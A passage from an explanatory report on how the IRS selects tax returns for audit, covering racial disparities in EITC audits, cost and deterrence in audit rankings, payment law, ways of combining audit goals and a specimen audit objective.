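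Without the limit, returns with substantial business income would make up about 93 percent of EITC audits if the model predicted total underreporting, compared with 3 percent if it predicted credit overclaims. These returns cost much more to examine.

Targeting overclaimed credits may be only one cause of racial disparities in audits. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that the IRS confirmed these disparities in its own research. The IRS identified two possible contributors: outdated models and limitations in the data used to check children's residence and relationships. Either could lead the IRS to audit Black claimants more often than non-Black claimants who overclaimed credits by the same amount.

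For tax year 2014, a focus on refundable credits was probably an important cause of the disparity among EITC claimants. The evidence does not establish how much of the disparity that focus caused, whether the IRS was right to prioritize errors in claiming these credits, or which target the agency uses in 2026. By 2024, the IRS was testing a new scoring model and judging it by the revenue its audits raised, according to GAO.

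### The revised finding on no-change rates

The later version of the study does not support the explanation that the IRS audits more Black taxpayers because it tries to keep its no-change rate low, which means choosing returns that are likely to contain some error, however small. This was a finding of the January 2023 working paper, and many accounts of the study give it as another reason for the disparity.

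In the abstract of their working paper, Elzayn and colleagues listed three policies that tended to increase the audit rate of Black taxpayers: minimizing the no-change rate, targeting wrongly claimed credits, and limiting audits of more complex EITC returns. The evidence on no-change rates came from a classification model that predicted whether a return had at least $100 of underreporting from any source. This model selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while a regression model that predicted the dollar amount selected them at a lower rate.

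Evelyn Smith, one of the researchers, explained in the Stanford HAI article that Black taxpayers have lower incomes on average and so have less income to leave out, so a search for large errors will tend to reach other people. Conversable Economist's *The IRS Audit Algorithm and Racial Effects* (2023) repeated the finding for a wider audience and said that the IRS partly designed its system to minimize the no-change rate. It quoted the working paper's statement that the classifier gave its highest probabilities of error to more Black than non-Black taxpayers.

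This comparison changed the target only from the size of an error to its likelihood, and still counted every kind of underreporting. Procedurally Taxing describes four selection methods from the working paper: the total underreporting oracle, a regression model for total underreporting, a classifier for total underreporting, and a model that predicted the amount of credit overclaimed. The four do not include a classifier for credit overclaims.

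The July 2024 version, which preceded the 2025 journal article, adds the missing combination. In that test, predicting likelihood instead of size lowered Black claimants' relative audit rate, the opposite of the earlier result. Elzayn and colleagues now call the effect ambiguous. They also tried other dollar thresholds for the classifier and found no consistent relationship between the threshold and the disparity. Since the evidence suggests that the IRS was looking for credit overclaims, they conclude that a preference for likely errors over large ones does not appear to explain the disparity. The 2024 abstract no longer mentions the no-change rate and instead emphasizes the decision to prioritize credit overclaims.

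The characteristics of the selected returns suggest why the effect changes direction. Compare the returns chosen by the two regression forests:

| Returns selected by | Any underreporting | Average underreporting | Any credit overclaim | Average credit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total underreporting | 90.2% | $10,164 | 81.8% | $2,174 |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 89.1% | $5,952 | 85.5% | $5,144 |

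The two sets of returns were about equally likely to contain an error, whether all underreporting counts or only credit overclaims, and differed mainly in the size of the errors. When all underreporting counts, ranking by size favors people with hidden business income, who are disproportionately non-Black. Ranking by likelihood removes much of that advantage, so more Black claimants move up the list. When only credits count, ranking by size favors large child-related claims, where auditors found more errors among Black claimants. Ranking by likelihood then moves business owners up, because most of them have overclaimed some credit, even if the amount is small.

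The same table shows that targeting overclaimed credits did not lead to fewer fruitless audits. About 10 percent of the returns chosen for the largest predicted total underreporting had no underreporting, compared with 11 percent of those chosen for the largest predicted credit overclaims.

The revision does not affect the finding by Black and colleagues that selecting audits by the likelihood of underreporting can shift them toward people with lower incomes. Their models covered all taxpayers and counted every kind of underreporting. Selecting by likelihood would not necessarily raise Black claimants' audit rate at an agency that looks only for credit overclaims.

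The IRS's actual no-change rate could still contribute to the disparity in a way these simulations do not test. GAO reports that the agency judges the DDb mainly by this rate, which unanswered audits help keep low. IRS officials told GAO that their recent research had found Black taxpayers less likely than others to respond to the agency's letters. A system judged by this rate could therefore select more Black taxpayers, whether or not their returns are wrong. The simulated classifiers learned from random research audits, so they cannot show how often this happens in the IRS's ordinary mail audits.

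## Counting audit costs, deterrence and the burden on taxpayers

The simulations by income and by race both fixed the number of audits, so a letter asking for a school record counted the same as a face-to-face examination of a business. When Black and colleagues instead limited the money the IRS could spend, every model selected low-income taxpayers for nearly all its audits. That result depends on how they measured costs, and it doesn't account for how an audit changes what people report later or how it burdens the person audited.

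### A budget of $125 million

To estimate the cost of an audit, the researchers multiplied the examiner's recorded hours by the hourly pay for that examiner's grade, then averaged these costs within groups of taxpayers who had similar incomes and filed similar forms. By this measure, the IRS spent an average of $125 million a year on audits from 2010 to 2014, or roughly $110 per audit. Audits of taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

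Targeting large errors is expensive if the number of audits stays the same. The regression forest's 1.1 million audits, which found $10.2 billion, would have cost about $500 million, compared with about $80 million for the random forest classifier's audits. Spending the additional $420 million would have found about $7.2 billion more, or $17 for each extra dollar, but the agency could not have afforded it on its actual budget of $125 million.

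The researchers then set a $125 million audit budget for each model and tested two ways of spending it. In one, the agency audits the returns with the highest predictions until the money runs out. In the other, it ranks returns by the prediction divided by the cost of the audit and works down the list.

| Model | Tax found, ranked by prediction alone | No-change rate | Tax found, ranked by prediction per dollar | No-change rate |
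|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
| Random forest classifier | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
| Random forest regression | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

When the agency ranked returns by prediction alone, the regression model found the least tax, although it had found the most when the number of audits was fixed. Its ranking put costly audits of high earners first, and these soon used up the $125 million budget. Ranking returns by predicted yield per dollar of audit cost raised the model's total almost tenfold, but nearly all the audits then went to people with low incomes. Within this experiment, finding more tax with the same budget conflicted with vertical equity.

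Dividing by audit cost also made it matter much less whether a model predicted the likelihood of an error or its size. The classifier found 90 percent as much as the regression model and selected people with similar incomes. Suppose one return has a 95 percent chance of error and costs $400 to audit, while another has a 30 percent chance and costs $25. The second scores about five times as high per dollar. Among plausible cases, probabilities cannot vary nearly as much as costs, so the classifier's new ranking mostly puts cheap audits first.

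This also explains why the classifier's no-change rate rose from 4 to 29 percent. When audits cost very little, the agency can afford many that find no significant error. At an average cost of $50, the budget would pay for 2.5 million audits, and about 725,000 would find no significant error. The same classifier produced about 39,000 such audits when the total was fixed at 1.1 million.

### How the cost figures favor mail audits

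The experiment assumes that the IRS keeps auditing each group as it does now. Low-income audits are cheap partly because the agency does them by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission of error, both of which Black and colleagues describe as policy choices. The agency has chosen differently in the past, conducting more than 80 percent of its audits in person in the 1990s, compared with about 85 percent by mail in 2023, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*.

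Because the researchers averaged costs partly by income, dividing by cost makes income directly affect the ranking. A high earner whose only problem is one doubtful deduction might be easy to audit by mail, but the model assigns that return the average cost for high earners who filed similar forms, so it cannot identify high-income returns that are cheap to audit.

The ratio also divides the tax detected in random research audits, which examine nearly the whole return, by the costs of ordinary audits. The researchers used ordinary costs because research audits take more time than the IRS would normally spend. But suppose a research audit finds $5,000 in unpaid tax, $2,000 from a child claim and $3,000 from unreported tips. A letter about the child, costing the IRS $25, would find only the $2,000. The experiment's method would give a return of $200 per dollar of cost, when the true figure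 is $80. This probably exaggerates the return on low-income audits most, because the IRS usually limits those audits to a few questions.

These costs cover examiners' time but leave out overhead, lawyers' fees and time spent on appeals. A fuller accounting gives much higher figures. Beer and colleagues cite averages of $564 for a mail audit and $6,418 for a face-to-face audit from *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025). By these averages, a face-to-face audit costs about 11 times as much as a mail audit, a much smaller ratio than 41 to one.

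The experiment also measures the tax that audits detect rather than the tax the IRS collects. Correcting for this might strengthen the financial case for auditing low earners by mail, because the IRS already holds the disputed money in a pre-refund audit, while a large bill sent to a business owner later can be much harder to collect.

The last doubtful assumption is that the IRS can move money from one kind of audit to another. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of examiners who do mail audits fell by 15 percent, while the number who do in-person audits fell by 25 to 40 percent. If trained examiners are scarcer than money, ranking returns separately for each group of examiners would be more useful than ranking them all in one list.

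The experiment therefore shows how a return-on-investment target can push audits toward low earners, but its $21.1 billion is not a forecast. That amount works out to $169 of detected tax per dollar spent, far above any return that Boning and colleagues report for the IRS's actual audits.

### What a new target would cost in EITC audits

An agency faces similar questions when it changes which errors count. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that auditing an EITC return cost an average of $369.70 if the return had substantial business income and $23.09 if it did not.

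Selecting audits by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted credit overclaims would raise the more expensive group's share of audits from 3 to 93 percent, which would increase the average cost per audit from about $33 to $345. The total cost of the 410,000 audits in the simulation would rise from roughly $14 million to $142 million. Detected tax would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion, so the agency would find $1.8 billion more for an extra $128 million.

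Switching from the credit target to the broader target finds about $14 of additional tax for each additional dollar spent. If the agency can get the extra money, this marginal return is the right figure for judging the switch. The average return is misleading because it falls from about $168 per dollar to about $29, which makes the switch look wasteful. If the agency's budget is fixed at $14 million, it would have to cut the number of audits by about 90% to adopt the broader target, and would find much less tax than before.

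The size of the gain depends on whether an ordinary audit could find the hidden income. Elzayn and colleagues note that mail audits may work better for checking business deductions than for finding unreported income. An examiner can ask for a receipt to support a deduction, but the plumber in the earlier example has no reason to send records of jobs he left off his return. The $369.70 average comes from ordinary audits, many of them done by mail, while the $4.1 billion comes from research audits.

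The switch finds about $4,400 more per audit, so the average cost of an audit could rise by roughly that amount before the gain disappeared. That is well above $345. It would not be enough if every business return needed a face-to-face audit at the overall average of $6,418, though this average includes returns far more complicated than a plumber's. The finding that detected tax would rise by more than costs is therefore plausible, but less certain than it appears from the examiner-time figures.

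### Revenue per dollar at different incomes

Boning and colleagues used internal IRS accounting data and records of individual audits to estimate what the agency earns from auditing people at different incomes. They found that an additional dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12 in revenue, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

This ranking is nearly the opposite of the one in the dollar-budget experiment, although both studies cover tax years 2010 to 2014. Boning and colleagues counted more of the agency's costs, which matters especially for mail audits because examiners spend so little time on them. They also studied audits the IRS had conducted, whereas Black and colleagues let a model pick the most promising returns at every income level, then assumed that each audit would find everything a research audit had found.

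Deterrence is another reason for the difference. The initial return across all audits was $2.17 per dollar spent. Boning and colleagues estimated that audits also led people to pay more tax in later years, which raised at least three times as much revenue as the audits themselves. For example, if an audit costs $1,000 and brings in $3,000, an additional $9,000 in later years raises the return from $3 to $12 per dollar. Leaving out deterrence can make an expensive audit look barely worthwhile even if most of the revenue it produces comes later.

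The study also separated average from marginal returns by examining a 40 percent fall in the number of audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. The average return is all revenue divided by all costs, while the marginal return is the revenue from a few more audits divided by the costs they add. Boning and colleagues found that marginal returns were higher than average returns, although one might expect them to be lower because an agency that ranks tax returns well audits the most promising ones first. Revenue per audit changed little, but an additional audit cost less than the average one because some costs are fixed.

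Suppose an office spends $400,000 on managers and computers and $600 on each of 1,000 audits. Its average cost per audit is $1,000, but one more audit adds $600. If every audit brings in $2,170, the average return is $2.17 per dollar and the marginal return is about $3.62.

Marginal returns can also fall quickly, for example if an agency has already audited the most obvious child claims. If mail audits have brought in $50 per dollar spent so far, but the next batch will bring in only $4 and the next face-to-face audits will bring in $8, the agency should spend its next dollar on face-to-face audits. A model that ranks individual tax returns by expected revenue per dollar can make this adjustment, but only if it has realistic estimates for those the agency has not been auditing.

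The $12 and $5 figures are still averages over broad groups, so the IRS cannot use them to choose which returns to audit within a group. The $5 estimate for low earners is also too high if mail audits deter less than face-to-face ones. Most audits of low earners are done by mail, while Beer and colleagues describe the earlier research on deterrence, including this study, as mostly based on random face-to-face audits.

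### How people report their income after an audit

An audit can change the audited person's later returns, which economists call specific deterrence, and it can make other people more careful, which they call general deterrence. In theory, the audited person could report either more or less income afterward. Someone who has just been caught may report more because they expect closer attention. But in laboratory experiments, some people report less after an audit because they assume another is unlikely so soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb will not land where the first one did.

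Beer and colleagues compared mail and face-to-face audits in data on about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. For tax year 2014, more than 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit, almost 14,000 had a mail audit, and the rest had none. The researchers weighted the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the risk score the IRS used to select returns. They then compared how each group's reported tax changed in later years.

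Timing turned out to matter. Some audits began before the taxpayer had filed the next year's return, and others began after it.

| Audit | Change in reported tax afterwards |
|---|---|
| Face to face, begun before the next return | Up 42% ($2,500), averaged over two years |
| Face to face, begun after the next return | Up 21% ($1,600) |
| By mail, begun before the next return | Down 3% ($71) in the first year and 6% ($127) in the second |
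| By mail, begun after the next return | Up 26% ($1,294) in the first year |

The face-to-face audits raised later reported tax in both cases. The early mail audits lowered it, and about half of all mail audits are early. The loss was about $200 over two years, which is much smaller than the adjustment from a typical successful audit but several times the $23 in examiner time that a simple EITC audit costs. An agency that ranks audits by yield per dollar should therefore count it.

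The results were similar for audits of returns from 2010 to 2013 and with a second method of matching taxpayers. The late audits cannot have affected a return that the taxpayer had already filed, so any difference between the groups on that return would suggest a flaw in the comparison.

Beer and colleagues could not explain why early mail audits backfired. The decline came mainly from people who had reported no taxable income and from those with incomes above $70,000. Further tests ruled out differences in the issues under review as the explanation, although early mail audits often concern refundable credits. The impersonality of letters alone cannot explain the result either, because late mail audits worked. People may not take the letters seriously. In an earlier survey of people the IRS had audited, most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited.

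The study covers self-employed people, so its percentages may not apply to a wage earner whose only problem is a child claim. The IRS also chose these taxpayers because their returns looked risky, and even 200 variables may not account for every difference between them and people it didn't audit. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that every audit deters equally. Adding the same deterrence bonus to each return would overstate the value of many mail audits and understate that of face-to-face ones.

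Deterrence is harder to interpret for EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits can dissuade people from claiming benefits for which they qualify. One of their sources is *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (2018), by John Guyton, Kara Leibel and others. When someone stops claiming the credit after an audit, the government saves money, but the audit may have either prevented an error or taken away support that Congress meant an eligible person to have. A model that simply adds the savings to an audit's return treats both outcomes as successes.

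### What an audit costs the taxpayer

The same problem affects the initial adjustment, because many EITC audits end without establishing whether the claim was right. Black and colleagues cite a study by Guyton, Leibel and others in which the finding of noncompliance rested on a missing reply, undeliverable mail or an insufficient response in as many as 75 percent of EITC audits. A missing reply takes little of the examiner's time and still produces an adjustment, so a model that divides adjustments by costs will rate such an audit highly whether or not the claim was valid.

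Taxpayers who do reply have to work out what the notice means and gather records, and they may pay someone to help. None of this appears in the IRS's budget. Elzayn and colleagues point out that replying can be harder for people with low incomes. High-income audits can involve more work and larger professional fees, but they rarely delay money that the taxpayer needs for rent. A frozen refund of $5,000 is three months' income for someone who earns $20,000 a year. The cleaner in the earlier example could wait almost four months for her money even if she proves her claim at the first attempt.

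An agency could include these costs by estimating a dollar burden for each audit. Suppose the burden is $800 for return A, the doubtful child claim, with $300 for the taxpayer's time and $500 for interest on a loan to cover the frozen refund. For return B, the EITC claim with business income, suppose the burden is $400, all for time. Both the returns and these burdens are invented. The expected adjustments are still $5,000 for A and $10,000 for B, and the audits still cost the IRS $25 and $370.

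| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment per dollar of IRS cost | $200 | $27 | A |
| Adjustment minus burden, per dollar of IRS cost | $168 | $26 | A |
| Adjustment per dollar of IRS cost and burden combined | $6 | $13 | B |

The order depends on whether the formula subtracts the taxpayer's burden from the adjustment or adds it to the cost of the audit. Subtracting it makes sense if the IRS budget is the only limit on audits, since a taxpayer's time does not use up that budget. With subtraction, A's audit costs so little that A stays ahead until its burden passes about $4,350. Adding the burden to the cost treats an hour of the taxpayer's time as being as scarce as an hour of the examiner's, and puts B first.

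Wrongful denials can put B ahead of A even under the more cautious formula. Suppose $2,000 of A's expected $5,000 adjustment comes from people who were eligible but could not prove it, so only $3,000 is a real overpayment. If the agency subtracts both the $2,000, as a harm, and the $800 burden from that $3,000, A's net value falls to $200, or $8 per dollar of IRS cost, compared with $26 for B. With these figures, B moves ahead once wrongful denials make up more than about 36 percent of A's expected adjustment. The IRS cannot determine that share from its audit results because they do not separate wrongful denials from real errors.

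## Writing the objective: goals, weights and limits

The formula can rank either the doubtful child claim or the plumber's return first, depending on how it treats wrongful denials and the burden on taxpayers. Better data would not settle how to treat them, because people disagree about what audits are for. An agency therefore needs a written objective that states what its audits should achieve and how to weigh those aims against each other.

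### Competing goals

People who would put refundable credits first point to how often the government pays the wrong amount. Such errors made up 26.5 percent of refundable credits in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, up from 21.9 percent in 2024 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The EITC's error rate ranged from 23 to 34 percent between fiscal years 2003 and 2024, according to TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS (*Assessment of Fiscal Year 2024 Compliance With Improper Payment Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

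Timing also supports their case, because the IRS must issue refunds within 45 days of the filing deadline or pay interest, and it often cannot check by then where a child lived. Auditing a claim before paying the refund avoids having to recover money from people who may already have spent it.

Critics of this view answer that audits can do little about the error rate. In the simulation by Elzayn and colleagues, the model that predicted credit overclaims selected about 410,000 returns with an average overclaim of $5,144, or $2.1 billion in total. To bring the overall rate below 10 percent in fiscal year 2024, the IRS would have had to prevent $11.7 billion in errors. That would take roughly two million audits as productive as the simulated ones, about four times as many as the IRS closed in fiscal year 2025. The Treasury attributes the errors mainly to complicated eligibility rules and a lack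 of data for checking claims. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Treasury says the rate will not fall below 10 percent unless the credits are restructured, including through legislation.

The argument about recovering money is stronger, but it doesn't require a special preference for credits. An agency could predict how much money it will keep or collect instead of how much an auditor will assess. A credit stopped before payment would then rank above an equally large tax bill that the agency is unlikely to collect.

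Those who would prioritize total underreporting argue that it involves more money. In *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget cites an IRS estimate that the gap between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time was roughly $600 billion for tax year 2022. Improper credit payments in 2025 were less than a twentieth of that. TIGTA also reports that the IRS would lose substantial revenue if it moved auditors from other work to credits.

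They also argue that equal debts deserve equal treatment. The plumber's error comes to $10,000 and the doubtful child claim to $5,000, yet an agency that counts only credits treats the plumber's error as smaller because only $2,000 of it is a credit. But an EITC audit can't recover much of the $600 billion, which includes tax owed by companies and by people who never filed. Even the plumber's hidden income may be hard to find by mail.

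A third group cares most about sparing compliant people an audit, which they see as a burden the government imposes on someone who did nothing wrong. The no-change rate is a poor measure of this goal, because an agency can lower it by auditing people who tend not to reply.

Others would avoid auditing the people it would hurt most, such as a parent who needs the refund for rent and can't get it during the audit. Fully exempting low-income taxpayers would create a loophole, because someone who hides most of their income also looks poor on paper. The IRS could avoid that problem by changing how it conducts these audits, such as by allowing more time to reply, accepting more kinds of proof, or releasing the undisputed part of a refund sooner.

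### What payment law requires

Elzayn and colleagues state that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other noncompliance. The main law to check this claim against is the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, enacted as *Public Law 116–117* (2020). For programs at risk of significant errors, an agency must publish estimates of improper payments, plans to correct them and targets for reducing them. It must also report an error rate below 10 percent for each program with a published estimate. None of these requirements concerns whom an agency audits.

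The law's definitions still direct attention to credits. A "payment" is a transfer of federal money to someone outside the government, so an overclaimed credit can count but tax avoided by hiding income does not. Of the plumber's $10,000 error, only the $2,000 credit overclaim could appear in the official rate. The law also counts underpayments as improper, so an agency cannot fully satisfy the law's purpose by paying eligible people too little.

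The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) labels a program "high-priority" if its improper payments cause losses of more than $100 million a year. Agencies must report to OMB on these programs every quarter, as the Social Security Administration explains in *Reducing Improper Payments*. Four tax credits met the definition in fiscal year 2024.

| Credit | Improper payment rate | Improper payments |
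|---|---|---|
| EITC | 27.3% | $15.9 billion |
| Additional Child Tax Credit | 10.7% | $3.4 billion |
| American Opportunity Tax Credit | 27.7% | $1.4 billion |
| Net Premium Tax Credit (health insurance) | 28.5% | $0.7 billion |

The "high-priority" label refers to the reporting duty and does not require the IRS to audit these credits first. Elzayn and colleagues explain that the rules effectively require a minimum number of random research audits, which supply the estimates, but don't directly limit changes to the number of operational audits. In its covering memo for the rules, OMB (2021) wrote of balancing risks and controls so that money serves its intended purpose. OMB (2026) has since revised the circular to which the rules were attached, but the 10 percent test is in the statute.

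The law leaves the IRS considerable discretion, as its conduct shows. None of the four credits met the 10 percent test in fiscal year 2024, yet the IRS had recently reduced audits of refundable credits, partly because it had audited low-income people disproportionately. OMB had earlier allowed the agency to keep a reduction target constant if the Treasury explained why in its annual financial report.

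The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021 complicates the claim by Elzayn and colleagues. According to TIGTA, the act directed the IRS to make eliminating improper payments "an utmost priority" and gave it 270 days to carry out outstanding TIGTA and GAO recommendations on the subject or report what was preventing it. But the duties TIGTA describes do not set a number of credit audits or a formula for choosing them, and the act came too late to explain the audits of 2014 returns. The claim holds if it means that Congress has not dictated the ranking, though Congress has expressed a preference.

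### The 1998 limit on enforcement measures

Another law restricts how the IRS uses enforcement results to manage its staff. At Senate hearings in September 1997, witnesses alleged that the agency's focus on enforcement statistics was encouraging officers to take unnecessary and illegal action against taxpayers. GAO recounted that the IRS's internal auditors then examined 12 districts and found an atmosphere largely driven by such statistics. Congress responded in 1998 by extending an existing ban, which had covered only employees who collect tax debts, to all IRS employees.

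Section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act bars managers from evaluating enforcement employees by records of enforcement results, such as dollars assessed or property seized, and from setting quotas for those results. Supervisors must certify every quarter whether anyone has broken this rule. The IRS must also judge all its employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly. About 37,000 employees were subject to the ban in September 2024, according to TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025).

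TIGTA found no prohibited use of results in the fiscal year 2024 staff evaluations it checked, after finding between 7 and 13 violations in each of the previous three years. But those evaluations came from only three offices, which employ about a tenth of the staff covered by the ban. TIGTA also found 29 lapses in paperwork on the fair-treatment standard and 21 missed quarterly certifications.

On its face, section 1204 does not stop the IRS from ranking returns by predicted dollars, because scoring a return is not evaluating an employee. The risk is that managers will turn the predictions into targets. Suppose a model predicts an average of $5,000 per case for an examiner's 100 cases. A manager who tells the examiner to bring in $500,000 has set an illegal quota and given the examiner a reason to reject good evidence.

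Goals for the number of cases also need care. An early version of the IRS regulations let managers set quantity goals for enforcement units only if they also used measures of quality, customer satisfaction and employee satisfaction.

### Three ways to combine goals

An agency with several goals can add them together, pursue one within limits, or give each its own share of the audits. Any of these methods can hide an important choice.

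**A weighted sum** gives every return a single score. Let U again be total underreporting, R the part that comes from overclaimed credits, and m the value the agency places on a dollar of credit overclaim compared with any other missing dollar:

score = E[U − R | x] + m E[R | x].

When m is 1, this is the expected adjustment, so the plumber scores $10,000 and the child claim $5,000. The child claim has $4,800 in credits and $200 in other tax, while the plumber has $2,000 and $8,000. The child claim therefore moves ahead when

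200 + 4,800m > 8,000 + 2,000m,

or when m is more than about 2.8. It would overtake the high-income return, which is missing $40,000 and has no credits, only if m were above 8.3.

Choosing a weight of 3 is a value judgment that stopping $1 of credit overclaim is worth as much as finding $3 of hidden income. Weights are harder to interpret when the goals have different units. If an agency gives "equal weight" to the probability of an error and its size in dollars, the high-income return gets 0.55 from the first and 40,000 from the second, so the probability has almost no effect on the ranking.

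**A main target with limits** avoids explicit weights. An agency might look for as much missing tax as possible while keeping its no-change rate at or below 30 percent. Suppose it can do 100 audits and has only two kinds of return to choose from, those like the high-income one and those like the plumber's, with plenty of each. Audits of the high-income returns find nothing 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the plumber's kind. The best mix within the limit is 40 high-income returns and 60 like the plumber's, which should find $2.2 million. Without the limit, the agency would audit 100 high-income returns and find $4 million.

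Lowering the limit to 29 percent changes the mix to 36 and 64, and the expected total falls to $2.08 million. The agency would give up $120,000 to avoid one more fruitless audit. Officials who approve a limit should see this figure, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much money they are giving up.

**Separate quotas** give each audit program a fixed number of cases, and a model ranks returns only within its own program. This is easy to manage because examiners have different skills. The quotas can also determine most of the outcome before any model runs. Suppose an agency reserves 900 audits for simple child claims and 100 for EITC returns with business income. If every return resembles the one from its program in the example, the agency will find $5.5 million whether its models predict credit overclaims or total underreporting, because changing the target only reorders returns within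 each program.

Moving 100 audits from the first program to the second would add $500,000 in adjustments and about $34,500 in examiner costs. Neither model could identify this option, because neither compares returns across programs. In the simulation by Elzayn and colleagues, a similar restriction, which fixed the share of complex business returns, weakened the effect of a new target on audit rates by race.

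Officials can detect the problem by comparing the last return each program selected. If one program's last return is worth $500 per examiner hour while another program is turning away returns worth $2,000 per hour, the quotas are costing money. Someone should have to justify that gap, though there may be a good reason for it, such as a shortage of trained staff.

### A specimen objective for EITC audits

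This invented example uses a main target with limits. It gives credits no extra weight, and its numbers are starting points that an agency would need to test.

| Item | Specimen wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity predicted | The dollars of error that the planned type of audit can establish and the IRS can expect to keep or collect. | A mail audit will not find everything a research audit would, and an assessment is not the same as money collected. |
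| Errors counted | Errors in income, deductions and credits, in either direction. Every dollar has the same weight. | Equal debts count equally. Including errors that hurt taxpayers gives a more honest total. |
| Threshold | Do not select a return with an expected correction below $1,000. Record a final correction below $200 as no change. | The first figure stops staff from opening weak cases just to fill a workload plan. The second keeps trivial corrections from counting as successes. |
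| Budget unit | Examiner hours, with separate totals for mail staff and staff trained in business returns. Rank by expected correction per hour within each group. | Examiners cannot all do the same work. Officials must review the split every year because it acts as a quota. |
| Non-response | Record the case as unresolved, not as an error or as no change. Follow up a random sample by phone or in person. | Silence does not establish that a claim was wrong. The sample shows how often it was. |
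| Groups monitored | Income, family type, sex and estimated race. Use race only for monitoring, never for selection. | A model can treat groups differently without using race as an input. |
| Limits that trigger review | More than 25% of audits unresolved; more than 25% with no change; or one group audited at over 1.5 times another's rate when their errors are similar. | Each limit starts an investigation, not an automatic correction that could cause another problem. |
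| Use of results | No manager may use dollar totals to evaluate examiners or set quotas for them. | Section 1204 prohibits it. |
| Approval | The IRS commissioner, after written advice from the National Taxpayer Advocate. Approval expires after one year. | Changing the target may require staff from another division, which no division head can order. |

Under these rules, the child claim would compete for mail examiners, and the plumber's return would compete for staff trained in business income. The small, near-certain error would drop out because its expected correction is only $600. An agency that wanted to prioritize credits would give credit dollars a weight of, say, 3 in the second line, where everyone who approved the document could see the preference.

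The rule on non-response would have the largest immediate effect. Almost 38 percent of EITC audits went unanswered in fiscal year 2022, which would have triggered a review of the program at once. The specimen also requires a follow-up sample, because if these cases were just removed from the training data, the model would learn only from people who answer letters.

Monitoring by race can reveal problems that a review of the model's inputs would miss. Elzayn and colleagues found that the score the Dependent Database uses to predict whether someone has wrongly claimed a child had uneven errors by race. The birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were also much more likely to lack information about the father, while information about the mother was missing about equally often for all groups. Federal policy since 2025 has discouraged disparate-impact analysis, so monitoring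 by race might need a separate legal review.

The specimen objective leaves deterrence out of the score. An agency could add it later if it had evidence that distinguished the errors audits prevent from the valid EITC claims they discourage.

### What the agency can publish

Taxpayers who knew the details of the IRS's scoring could shape their returns around them. Evaders could also use a published $1,000 selection threshold to estimate how much they could hide. The agency should therefore keep its detailed inputs, their weights in the model, and its cutoffs confidential.

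Most of the objective is less risky to publish. Evaders gain little from learning how the IRS records unanswered letters, which groups it monitors, what triggers a review, or who approved the policy. The types of error the objective counts are also fairly safe to publish, and the government has already disclosed them in outline for the Dependent Database, along with the database's use of birth and custody records. Taxpayers can't easily alter a custody record, so knowing that the IRS uses it helps them less than knowing which deduction attracts attention.

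It is harder to judge whether an agency should publish how it splits audits between programs. If it announced that only 3 percent of next year's EITC audits would go to business returns, a contractor might decide that hiding income was safe. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing the split in broad categories after the year's audits have closed, although evaders could still guess that the next year's would be similar.

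TIGTA's report on improper payments shows that partial disclosure is possible. It redacts some details of what happens when two people claim the same child, but explains that the IRS marks both accounts and uses this information when deciding whether to open an audit or send an advisory letter.

If the agency does not publish any of its objective, outsiders cannot tell whether an uneven pattern of audits comes from a deliberate priority, a poor prediction or a staffing quota. Members of Congress who want different audit priorities then do not know which of the three to change.

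Secrecy also gives the public an unbalanced view of tax errors, because payment law requires the IRS to publish error rates and reduction targets for credits. Huang, who directs the Tax Law Center at NYU Law, urged the Treasury in 2023 to remove reporting requirements that draw far more attention to refundable credits than to much larger sources of noncompliance. The IRS could instead keep publishing the credit error rates and add the amount of each kind of error its audits found, without revealing how it chose returns.

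## Testing the model before and after it is used

Even when a written objective defines what a model should look for, the finished model may find it more reliably for some people than for others. The agency can discover many of these differences by testing the model on past returns. It also needs a live trial, because a model that did well on old returns can behave differently on new ones.

### Comparing the model with an oracle

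Elzayn and colleagues trained a model to predict credit overclaims, and it produced a racial gap in audit rates of 1.75 percentage points. The oracle, which predicts the same target perfectly, produced a gap of 1.08 points. Perfect prediction would therefore have removed about two fifths of the disparity, and the rest came from the choice of target.

This comparison works only if the model and the oracle have the same target. The oracle for total underreporting selected Black claimants for audit less often than other claimants, so comparing the credit model with it would mix the effect of the target with the effect of prediction errors.

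The researchers also derived a formula for how much each kind of prediction error contributes. It uses three rates for each group, which they estimated by weighting.

| Symbol | Meaning | Black claimants (B) | Other claimants (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Share of the group that the oracle selects | 2.309% | 1.230% |
| π | False positive rate: among people the oracle leaves out, the share the model selects | 2.236% | 0.886% |
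| ν | False negative rate: among people the oracle selects, the share the model misses | 71.547% | 82.282% |

The oracle's disparity, D_O, is c_B − c_N, or 1.079 points. The model's disparity, D_M, is

D_M = (1 − c_N)(π_B − π_N) + c_N(ν_N − ν_B) + D_O(1 − ν_B − π_B).

| Source of the disparity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Different false positive rates | 0.9877 × (2.236 − 0.886) | 1.333 |
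| Different false negative rates | 0.0123 × (82.282 − 71.547) | 0.132 |
| The oracle's own disparity, reduced by errors | 1.079 × (1 − 0.71547 − 0.02236) | 0.283 |
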